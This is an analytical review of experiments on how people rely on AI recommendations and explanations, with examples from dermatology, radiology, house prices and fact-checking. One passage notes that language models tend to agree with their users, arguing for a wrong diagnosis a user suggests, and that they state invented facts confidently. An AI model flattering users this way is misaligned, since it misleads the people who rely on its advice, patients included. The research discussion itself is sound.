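$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\text{not } h \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} + \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

In words, the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence.

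Suppose that 10% of the lesions a dermatologist examines are melanomas, so the odds that any one is a melanoma are 1 to 9 before she looks at it. One lesion is asymmetric, has recently changed colour and has regular pigmentation. The likelihood ratios in this example are invented, and each weight is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a weight of 1 doubles the odds.

| | Odds or ratio | Logarithm |
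|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1/9 | −3.2 |
| Asymmetric shape | 4 | +2.0 |
| Recent change of colour | 3 | +1.6 |
| Regular pigment | 1/2 | −1.0 |
| After the evidence | 2/3 | −0.6 |

The three ratios multiply to 6, which raises the odds of melanoma to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Although the evidence clearly favours melanoma, the lesion is still more likely to be something else. A dermatologist who sees only the weights may forget how rare melanoma is. If only 1% of the lesions she examines were melanomas, the same findings would raise the probability to just under 6%.

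Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent, both among melanomas and among other lesions. Suppose instead that asymmetric lesions always change colour and symmetric ones never do. Once she has seen the shape, the change of colour adds nothing, so the combined ratio is 2 instead of 6 and the probability of melanoma is 18%. The tool would have counted the same evidence twice. To avoid this, a designer can calculate the weight of each finding given the ones before it, but this requires knowing how often the findings occur together.

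With more than two possible diagnoses, the weights can be wrong even if the findings are independent within each disease, because "not melanoma" is then a mixture of diagnoses. Suppose half the other lesions are moles and half are basal cell carcinomas, and that two findings each occur in 50% of melanomas, 20% of moles and 80% of basal cell carcinomas. Each finding then occurs in 50% of the other lesions, the same as in melanomas, so its weight for melanoma is zero. But both findings occur together in 25% of melanomas and 34% of the other lesions, so the pair counts against melanoma.

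### House prices in Ames

To test the method, Le and colleagues recruited 302 people through Prolific. Participants saw six facts about a house in Ames, Iowa, such as its age and the quality of its construction. They then divided 100 points among three possible price ranges (low, medium and high) to show how likely they thought each one was. A simple classifier that treats the six facts as independent calculated the weights, which appeared as bars for or against a price range. Each participant used one of three designs:

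- **Recommendation:** the classifier's chosen range, with the evidence for and against it.
- **Explanation only:** the same evidence, without saying which range it referred to.
- **Evidence for each range:** a menu that showed the evidence for and against whichever range the participant selected, with no recommendation.

Everyone worked through three examples with answers and then judged 12 houses. The researchers chose the houses so that the classifier was wrong about six of them. Participants earned £4, plus £2 if they got at least nine right.

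The researchers measured performance with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the likelihood a participant gave to an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. In the two groups without a recommendation, overreliance and underreliance refer to agreeing or disagreeing with a prediction that participants never saw.

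| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence for each range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence for each range had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups, though the effect was small. They relied on the classifier's wrong predictions much less than people who saw a recommendation, but also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. They took no longer. All three groups still scored worse than the 0.25 someone would get by giving every answer a likelihood of 50%.

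The table does not show how many houses people got right, but this can be estimated from the other figures. The researchers' formula counts every wrong answer on the six houses the classifier misjudged as overreliance, even those that differ from the classifier's. If they used this formula, people got about 61% of the houses right with evidence for each range, 54% with a recommendation and 52% with an explanation only. If they counted only answers that matched the classifier's, as in their written definition, these percentages are upper limits.

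The classifier's accuracy probably matters a great deal to this result. Compared with a recommendation, evidence for each range made people 20.6 percentage points less likely to rely on a wrong prediction and 6.6 points less likely to accept a right one. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, accuracy improves only when

$$(1-p)\times 20.6 > p \times 6.6$$

Leaving out the recommendation leads to better decisions as long as the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. In the experiment it was right half the time, so people gained a lot by relying on it less. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would make their decisions worse.

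The design also changed both whether people saw a recommendation and how much evidence they could see. People with a recommendation saw evidence about one price range, while people without one could see evidence about all three. The second group may have done better because they were not given an answer or because they had more information. Results from the explanation-only group suggest that hiding the answer is not enough. People in that group relied on wrong predictions no more than people with evidence for each range, but they also rejected 41% of the right ones, and their Brier score was no better than that of people who saw a recommendation.

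This result gives some support to Miller in his disagreement with Fok and Weld, who expected evaluative AI to work by making people think. People who weren't shown the answer had plenty to think about, but they did better only when they also had evidence they could compare. However, the explanation-only group had an unusually awkward task, because its members had to work out which price range the bars referred to before they could use them. A group given a recommendation and the evidence for all three ranges would have been a better comparison.

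In a second experiment, another 95 people judged the same houses and explained their answers. On ten of the 12 houses, people shown evidence for each price range mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups. Some also became less certain when they noticed that two ranges had similar support. But on one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone shown evidence for each range chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Leaving out the recommendation did not prevent this mistake, because the evidence came from the same classifier, which was wrong about this house.

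People in the main experiment did not report feeling more in control with evidence for each range than with a recommendation. They also liked the two designs about equally and found them about equally difficult. Miller expected the design without a recommendation to give people more control and take more effort. But each participant used only one design, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### From houses to skin lesions

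In *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues adapted the method to photographs and built a web application for skin lesions. A dermatologist uploads a photograph and selects one of seven diagnoses. The program then marks features in the photograph and shows how strongly each one counts for or against that diagnosis.

The features come from one of two methods. The first looks for 12 named signs, such as "blue whitish veil" and "irregular streaks", which the program has learned from a separate set of labelled images. The second finds recurring visual patterns by itself and calls them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. It shows each pattern in five training images so the dermatologist can work out what it represents. The unnamed features take more effort to interpret, but they could make a fault easier to notice. If "Feature 3" turns out to be surgical ink in every example, the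 dermatologist can ignore it. The house-price paper suggests multiplying each weight by the importance a person gives it, so that a clinician could, for example, set the weight of dense hair on a lesion to zero.

So far, the researchers have tested how well the program classifies images. On 140 test images, the best version with unnamed features scored 80.6 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80.3 for the ordinary neural network it was based on and 79.5 for the version with named signs. So showing evidence this way need not make the classifier worse. The researchers left evaluation by dermatologists to future work, so the results do not show whether the evidence helps anyone make a diagnosis.

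The program could also give misleading weights in a clinic. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of all seven diagnoses, so moles made up only a sixth of the lesions that were not melanomas. Most of the harmless spots a dermatologist sees are likely to be moles, and a finding that separates melanoma from the six other diagnoses in equal numbers may not separate it from moles. Several of the named signs overlap, so the program may count the same evidence twice. For instance, "atypical pigment network" and "irregular pigmentation" probably often occur together.

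### An independent test

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested Miller's proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as age, education, smoking and life satisfaction, and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the national median. Participants earned £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates, because Kornowicz wanted each decision to matter.

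The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment. Kornowicz used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts that produced it, to sort the facts into evidence for and against a high income. Participants saw this evidence as bars and as text.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
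| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group represented Miller's proposal. Kornowicz had predicted that it would make the best decisions, but it had the worst average score. None of the score differences were statistically significant. All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the two without it, though participants did not report more mental effort.

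The 91 people in the last group could open the evidence for and against with separate buttons, and 57 of them (63%) opened it for all four people they judged. The others skipped at least some of it, as Miller had feared. When participants described how they had made their decisions, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, compared with 2.0 for those with only a recommendation and 1.6 for those who could request evidence. The evidence therefore does not seem to have made people examine each case more closely, although some may have described the AI's contribution instead of listing facts.

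Unlike the study of house prices, this experiment compared two groups that saw the same evidence, one with a recommendation and one without. The group without a recommendation scored 0.016 better, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.049 better to 0.017 worse. With only four decisions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or a small harm.

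### Why the results might differ

The two experiments do not necessarily contradict each other. Kornowicz found no clear benefit, but his data are also compatible with an improvement as large as the one in the house-price study. If the results do differ, the AI's accuracy is a likely reason. The AI was right half the time in the house-price study and 75% of the time in Kornowicz's. The higher figure is close to the point where the changes in behaviour seen in the house-price study would no longer raise accuracy.

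The number of possible answers may matter too. Someone who sees a recommendation of "medium" with its evidence still knows little about the case for "high". Kornowicz's participants had only two answers to choose from, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was no third option to overlook. Miller's own example has seven diagnoses, far more than the number of answers in either experiment.

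Kornowicz points to other differences between the studies. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, his participants had to ask for the evidence, while the house-price tool displayed the evidence for a low price until participants selected another range. His participants also considered 20 facts instead of six. In a pretest, people had trouble understanding the bars, so he added text. The house-price participants had only bars, but they had more practice, with three worked examples before 12 judgements.

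In both experiments, the AI calculated its evidence from facts already on the screen, so people got no new information about the house or the person. Guo's group showed that such evidence can help only people who were not making full use of those facts, so there may have been little room for improvement.

### A ship that might be fishing illegally

Miller also helped run a third experiment in which one group got no recommendation. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) asked 275 people to watch for illegal fishing. Participants saw a ship's route so far, judged which of three ports it was heading for, and then decided whether to send the coast guard.

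The tool calculated the weight of evidence from the whole route up to each point, without having to treat each movement as independent. In the paper's example, a car may be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. When the car turns towards the petrol station and supermarket, the evidence for both becomes positive. When it then passes the turning for the petrol station, the evidence for that destination falls below zero and the evidence for the supermarket grows. The tool showed the most important movement for and against each destination.

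One group saw this evidence for every possible goal, without a prediction. Another saw the goal the algorithm rated most likely, with an explanation, and a third saw the probability of each goal, also with an explanation. Everyone judged six scenarios, and the algorithm was wrong half the time, as in the house-price study.

On the ship's destination, people who saw only evidence did better than people who saw a single prediction in three scenarios and worse in the other three. They did significantly better than people who saw probabilities in only one scenario and about the same in the rest. On sending the coast guard, they did better than people who saw a single prediction in one scenario, worse in two and about the same in the others. They did better than people who saw probabilities in two scenarios and no differently in four.

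The researchers think that evidence helps in complex scenarios and that a prediction is enough in simple ones, but one of the three scenarios where a single prediction did better was meant to be complex. The same pattern could also appear if people simply followed the prediction and the algorithm happened to be right in those three scenarios and wrong in the other three.

The reliance figures fit either explanation. For decisions about the ship's destination, evidence without a prediction reduced overreliance and increased under-reliance, both significantly. For decisions about sending the coast guard, the researchers report no significant difference in overreliance, although their p-value of 0.02 would usually count as significant. Under-reliance fell slightly, but this could easily be due to chance.

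People who saw only evidence finished faster than those who saw probabilities, and about as fast as those who saw a single prediction. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the evidence-only group may not have examined every option and may have used the evidence to confirm their existing views. If so, they saved time by skipping the comparison that the tool was supposed to encourage.

### When the prediction stays on the screen

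Two other studies can show whether people want evidence and how they use it. Because both also show participants the AI's prediction, they can't show whether the recommendation does harm.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing a system that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, as a percentage, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used the system with nine babies. They saw its prediction only after they had decided on treatment, because the hospital wanted to limit the system's effect on patients.

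The developers first showed the prediction alone. The clinicians were slightly worried about the second baby, but the system gave a risk of only 1%. One of them asked to see what the system had seen in the video. The team had expected to need technical explanations such as feature importance, but instead built a graph showing the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. The clinicians could then replay the parts with the highest risk. For the third baby, the predicted risk rose near the end of the video, and the clinicians found a clenched fist. They knew this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but was usually harmless on its own.

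The disagreement was stronger over the eighth baby. The system predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and carried out another assessment, in which the baby did not do well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the baby more closely. Like most of the radiologists who decided first in Fogliato's experiment, they kept their main conclusion, but the graph gave them a specific part of the video to check, and checking it affected what they did next.

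This is good evidence that some experts will examine evidence when they are responsible for the patient. The clinician who asked to see the information the system had used said that she would be accountable for the final decision and wanted to judge the prediction for herself. But the study had only three clinicians and no comparison group, and for most of the babies the clinicians had little reason to disagree with the system. It also did not measure whether their decisions became more accurate. The graph helps people check a prediction they can already see, so it is at least as close to the checkable explanations that Fok and Weld favour as it is to Miller's proposal.

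In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with a language model that labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used. One group also saw an explanation of the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. The model was right about half the claims.

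After each claim, participants said which information they had used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives the results:

| Information used | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% |
| Explanation | 51.8% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's certainty | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

The explanation figure includes the group that got no real explanation, only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. In that group, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups with explanations. People may therefore treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence. But the explanations did not significantly increase overreliance. Participants used the model's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

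Earlier studies found that only 10% to 28% of people followed links from an AI's answer to its sources. Warren and colleagues think their participants read more because the documents were on the same screen. Participants may also have read the documents, even though a verdict was available, because they contained facts participants might not know. The bars in the other experiments mostly interpreted facts that participants had already seen.

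The task was also unusual. In a pilot study, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and some read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to using the AI's prediction or doing more research. This made people consider the AI, but it also let them reject its prediction without finding the right answer. The study shows that people often look at accessible evidence and, when they have it, can use a prediction selectively, but not whether they would have judged the claims better without the prediction.

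### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would give people the same evidence with and without a recommendation. It should test dermatologists on cases with several possible diagnoses, using Kornowicz's four groups, which receive no AI help, a recommendation, evidence, or both. The evidence should cover every diagnosis in both groups that receive it. Otherwise, a difference could again come from giving one group more information.

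Some recent experiments use parts of this design. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares people who explore evidence for different interpretations with and without a recommendation. Its 290 participants are laypeople who judge whether a theme is present. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses medical emergencies in which information about a patient arrives over time. Its 35 participants see some cases with information organised by a simulated AI, and others with a recommendation as well. The simulated AI is right 75% of the time, and each participant sees only six recommendations, so at that rate one or two would be wrong.

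The dermatologists would need to see many more mistakes than that, but the AI should still be about as accurate as one they might use in practice. An AI that is right 85% of the time would make about 30 mistakes on 200 lesions. Researchers should report the dermatologists' decisions separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, since leaving out the recommendation seems to reduce reliance on both.

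They should also measure whether a dermatologist becomes better at recognising melanoma or just quicker to diagnose it. The *Hidden Bias* experiment uses two measures from signal detection theory that separate these:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

In this case, $H$ is the share of melanomas that the dermatologist calls melanoma, and $F$ is the share of other lesions that she calls melanoma. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means she is better at telling melanomas from other lesions, while a lower $c$ means she is more willing to call any lesion a melanoma. An AI that often recommends "melanoma" could lower her $c$ without raising her $d'$.

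The dermatologists should also be accountable for their decisions, as Miller assumes. Small payments to laypeople are a poor substitute for that accountability. Researchers could ask dermatologists to diagnose new lesions before the laboratory results arrive and later defend their decisions to colleagues. To protect patients, another doctor who had not seen the AI's advice could decide on treatment.

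If dermatologists shown only the evidence made better decisions than those also shown a recommendation, Miller would have a strong case for leaving the recommendation out. If the two groups did equally well and both did better than the group shown only a recommendation, the evidence would be worth showing, but there would be no need to hide the AI's answer. If dermatologists did best with both, hiding the answer would harm patients, even if it made the dermatologists less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

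## Do the findings hold for experts and for chatbot answers?

Experiments of this kind rarely recruit practising dermatologists. Most of the studies behind the competing views paid people online small sums to judge reviews, meals, mazes or house prices with a classifier that chose from a short list of answers. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a count of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer, of which only three measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

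Experts could be better or worse than online workers at catching an AI's mistakes. A dermatologist knows that ink is not a sign of cancer, and she is responsible for what happens to the patient. But she is also busier, and she may have seen the classifier be right hundreds of times. If experts already catch the mistakes that online workers miss, there is less reason to interrupt them or hide the AI's answer. The findings also may not hold for language models, because they explain their answers in fluent prose and can give almost any answer.

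### Physicians and chest X-rays

In an experiment published in 2024, 220 American physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI tool. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. About four in five were still in training. For each of eight cases, the physicians read a short note about the patient, opened the X-ray and then saw the tool's diagnosis, which they could accept, edit or discard. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supported the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

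| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference between the boxes and the typical example was highly significant when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance, although two such cases per physician may have been too few to detect a real difference.

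The drop from the first row to the second matters more here. The researchers randomly chose which of the eight X-rays came with wrong advice for each physician, so harder cases can't explain a fall of 59 to 69 percentage points. Despite their medical training, physicians did far worse with wrong advice than with right advice. But nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice misleading.

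The boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers called reliance without verification. Physicians with boxes did not catch more of the wrong diagnoses, though they should have if the boxes simply made checking faster, as a highlighted path does in a maze. Over all eight cases, their accuracy works out to about 75.5%, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the tool.

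Expertise did make some difference. When the advice was right, the boxes helped non-radiologists more than the typical example did only if the tool's reported confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Perhaps radiologists needed no help with the clearer suggestions but could use a vague pointer, whereas the others needed a precise one. Radiologists' ratings of the advice also depended more on whether it was right, so they seem to have recognised some of the bad advice.

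The experiment compared two explanations with each other, so it can't show whether either was better than no explanation. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without marks on the image. But all of its advice was correct, so anything that made physicians more willing to agree would have looked like an improvement. In both experiments, each physician reviewed only eight cases. *Do as AI say*, which reports a similar online test with physicians, cautions that such tests can't fully reproduce the risks of real decisions or physicians' discussions about a patient.

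### Between following and ignoring

A physician choosing a treatment has more options than accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) studied AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that clinicians neither simply followed the advice nor ignored it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* summarises the study, reporting that clinicians rated the recommendations as more useful when they came with feature importance and, while thinking aloud, found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive. This gives some support to Miller, who wants tools to help people compare their options, but the crowdworker experiments showed that people can find an explanation persuasive without making better decisions.

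Some physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* started from a decision tool's recommendation, but many preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. When physicians could no longer follow the tool's reasons, they often went back to their own assessment. Those who assessed first had, in effect, chosen the "decide first" form of cognitive forcing for themselves. Questioning their assessments this way may not have changed them much, since Fogliato's veterinary radiologists also decided first and rarely revised their answers.

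### The same explanation for patients and doctors

The most direct comparison between laypeople and doctors is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In its first experiment, 623 laypeople learned the warning signs of melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 lesions was a melanoma or a mole. A classifier labeled ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone who saw its answer also saw its confidence, and most also got a heatmap, similar images or a few written reasons.

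The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a layperson. When the classifier mislabeled a mole as melanoma, GPT-4V therefore gave reasons to think it was melanoma. In one example, it pointed out that the two halves of the lesion had different shapes, which was a fair description of the mole, which was irregular but harmless.

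| Change in laypeople's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Bansal's group found the same pattern with crowdworkers, and it suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI. The extra harm from written reasons, compared with no explanation, was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four versions were not.

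Compared with the AI's answer alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At these rates, they raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A patient with a good classifier would be right more often overall with written reasons, but would make more mistakes when the classifier fails. Laypeople benefited even from reasons that dermatologists had rated as poor, which is hard to explain if the laypeople were judging the reasons on their merits.

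The second experiment gave 153 primary-care doctors a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases such as eczema and Lyme disease and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points). In MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference between the bare prediction and written reasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

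When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. They suggest that laypeople use the AI's reasons to form an opinion, while doctors check those reasons against an opinion they already have.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. People who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a doctor's own diagnosis is wrong and she replaces it with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has accepted bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so accepting bad advice would have clearly lowered their scores.

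The researchers' other measure has a similar problem. They call a participant "deferential" if she gets every case wrong that the AI gets wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this means she agreed with the AI each time, but a doctor who can type any disease may simply not know the answer. If doctors are right on 11.5% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and each doctor sees two or three of them, roughly three-quarters would count as deferential even if they never saw the AI's advice. The finding that deferential doctors were less accurate to begin with is therefore almost unavoidable.

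To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the doctors. This is better evidence, but it relies on the same measure, and students who know less about skin disease would miss more of these cases anyway. The explanation that doctors check the AI's reasons against their own also fits poorly with an earlier result. Chanda and colleagues found that, in cases where clinicians and their AI had reached the same diagnosis, clinicians' trust was only very slightly higher when the AI's reasons matched theirs (a correlation of 0.087).

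The doctors' larger problem may have been under-reliance. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time. Their accuracy was about 60% when a correct answer anywhere among their three diagnoses counted. Many may have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

Written reasons did help doctors in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. For laypeople, however, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

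### Seeing the answer first

In both experiments, some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. But seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential participants, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among laypeople (not significant after adjustment) and by 19 points among doctors who saw written reasons.

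Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, presents the second figure as the weak point in doctors' resilience. But the 153 doctors were split across eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to only three or four people. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists also followed the AI more when they saw its advice from the start. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the order affects how much experts follow the AI, but they give no good reason to think that deciding first makes experts more accurate overall.

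The people who gain most from advice may also be the least able to spot bad advice. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a randomised trial in which AI raised non-expert physicians' diagnostic accuracy from 43.8% to 53.9%. Among trainees from outside dermatology, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 54.7%. A hospital that gave the tool only to people who could reliably catch its mistakes would withhold it from those it helped most.

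### Sixty patients and an invented disease

Miller's point about practice and feedback suggests that an expert who can't judge a piece of advice might still learn from its results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested something close to this on 223 physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

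The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. Its true effect is the difference between two recovery rates:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the effect was 50 points. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

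| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated patients according to the labels and ended up believing them. In the first experiment, those who rated the AI as less reliable followed the labels about as closely as those who trusted it more. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in the general public.

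Part of the reason may be that the physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. In both experiments, their ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have judged the drug by its apparent successes and forgotten to subtract the recoveries that would have happened anyway. Limited evidence can't explain everything, though, because in the second experiment physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, yet still rated the useless drug as moderately effective.

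Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying this to medicine. They recruited the physicians through Prolific and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. The disease was invented, so the physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge, and deferring to an established classification is often sensible. No comparison group saw labels from a human colleague or worked without labels, so the experiments don't show that the AI itself made the difference. They do show that even physicians with an average of more than ten years' experience don't always recognize a faulty system after practice with immediate feedback. This matters for any plan to let doctors discover an AI's weaknesses on the job, where feedback comes later and less often. For example, a dermatologist who leaves a lesion alone because the classifier calls it harmless may never find out that it was a melanoma.

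### When the adviser writes its own answer

A chatbot produces both the answer and the reasons, whereas the language model in the dermatology study only explained a classifier's diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several features of language models that can make mistakes harder to catch. The models present invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones, and they can't yet reliably indicate how uncertain an answer is. They tend to agree with their users, so someone who suggests a wrong diagnosis may receive better arguments for it. They also answer questions on every subject, so a person who has seen good answers about one may expect equally good answers about another.

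Free-form answers also make reliance harder to measure. If our dermatologist asks a chatbot about the lesion, the reply may name the right disease, give a bad reason for it and suggest a treatment that is partly right. The ratios proposed by Schemmer's group require each piece of advice to be either right or wrong. To use them here, researchers would have to divide the reply into separate claims and find out which ones she accepted. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed right answer.

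Chatbots have one advantage over heatmaps because they can cite sources for people to open. A quotation that settles the question is the kind of explanation Fok and Weld recommend. But a citation can make an answer look authoritative to someone who never opens the source. Ibrahim's group mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up any of them would have exposed the problem. Most of Warren's participants opened the sources, though fewer did so when the answer also came with an explanation.

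Xu and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside medicine. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, found that language models' explanations can lead people to rely on the models too much. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade because they are easy to follow. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar images, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete account. A paragraph may also change what people see, since someone who has just read that a lesion has an irregular border will probably find one.

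Experts have had mixed results with language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. They earned credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as for the diagnosis itself. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Too much trust can't have been the main problem, since physicians who simply adopted the model's answers would have scored far better.

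*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists gained more. It compared a language model's ordinary answer with two longer versions, one with several possible diagnoses and one with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists' accuracy with the step-by-step version was 12.2% higher than with no model, 7.2% higher than with the ordinary answer and 9.7% higher than with the version giving several diagnoses. The step-by-step version also led to more appropriate reliance, while the version giving several diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

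This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help experts, and it fits the view that people need something they can check. A radiologist who reads the steps may notice one that doesn't match the image. The result also counts against a simple version of Miller's proposal, because showing several diagnoses did not protect radiologists, but the format did not let them choose which diagnoses to explore, as Miller's prototype does.

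The result is harder to reconcile with the results for primary-care doctors, who gained least from written reasons. For them, the difference between formats may be due to chance. They also knew far less about the diseases in question than radiologists know about scans, and the text they read gave a few bullet points in support of another system's label. A step-by-step argument probably helps only readers who know enough to find a faulty step.

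### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

A doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, and anyone else can admit that they don't know. But most experiments on reliance require participants to choose an answer. Valerio Capraro and his co-authors let participants decline to answer in a series of experiments that IBM Think reported in 2026, before peer review. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and some participants could consult a language model.

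In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, while people with access to it declined only 6% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and people with the model 9.2%, yet those with the model were about two and a half times as confident. They were still less willing to decline when the advice appeared without their asking for it. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people more careful, but those with the model still declined far less often.

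The researchers picked these questions because the model almost always got them wrong, so the fall in accuracy is close to what you would expect from people who follow it. It doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. With a model that was usually right, answering more questions would mostly be a good thing. The loss of doubt is more informative, because most participants seem to have treated the model's answer as knowledge rather than as one more uncertain opinion about an obscure detail.

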